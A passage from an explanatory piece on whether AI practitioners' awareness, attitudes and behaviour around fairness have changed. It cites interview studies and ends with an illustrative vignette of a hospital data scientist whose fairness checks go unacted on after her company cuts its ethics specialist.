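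The petition may instead reflect a change in what people worry about. The 2018 Google protest was about military use of AI, while the petition is about how fast AI will develop. Britain's renamed institute also shifted its focus from bias to security. Engagement might therefore seem to be falling if we count only fairness work, or surging if we count only concern about advanced AI.

### Awareness, attitudes and behavior

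Awareness, attitudes and behavior have not clearly moved together. The evidence is strongest that awareness has grown. People at many companies now test and document systems more regularly, but other companies have cut the teams that supported such work. Attitudes are the hardest to judge, because researchers have rarely asked the same practitioners, years apart, how much speed or accuracy they would give up for fairness.

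In *Bridging the gap* (2025), interviews with managers and executives showed that companies had put ethical principles into practice less widely than one might expect. The research also surveyed developers and found that ethical AI programs depended partly on developers' attitudes toward technology, their confidence in their own ability and what they thought others expected of them.

Those expectations may explain how awareness can rise while effort falls. When a company closes an ethics team, its engineers still know about bias, but they may reasonably infer that management cares less about it. *Excuses, excuses* found that developers felt responsible for more than their assigned role, but lacked a strong community to discuss their choices with and a workplace that made it easy to act on them.

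A data scientist on the hospital project could have lived through all of these changes. In 2019 she had never heard of a fairness test. By 2022 she had taken a course and learned to compare the model's errors for rich and poor patients. In 2024 her employer began requiring the comparison, and a specialist helped her correct a gap. The next year the company dismissed the specialist. She still runs the test and understands the result better than she did in 2022. But when it shows a new gap, she records the number and moves on because nobody will give her time to fix it, so the patients have lost most of the benefit.
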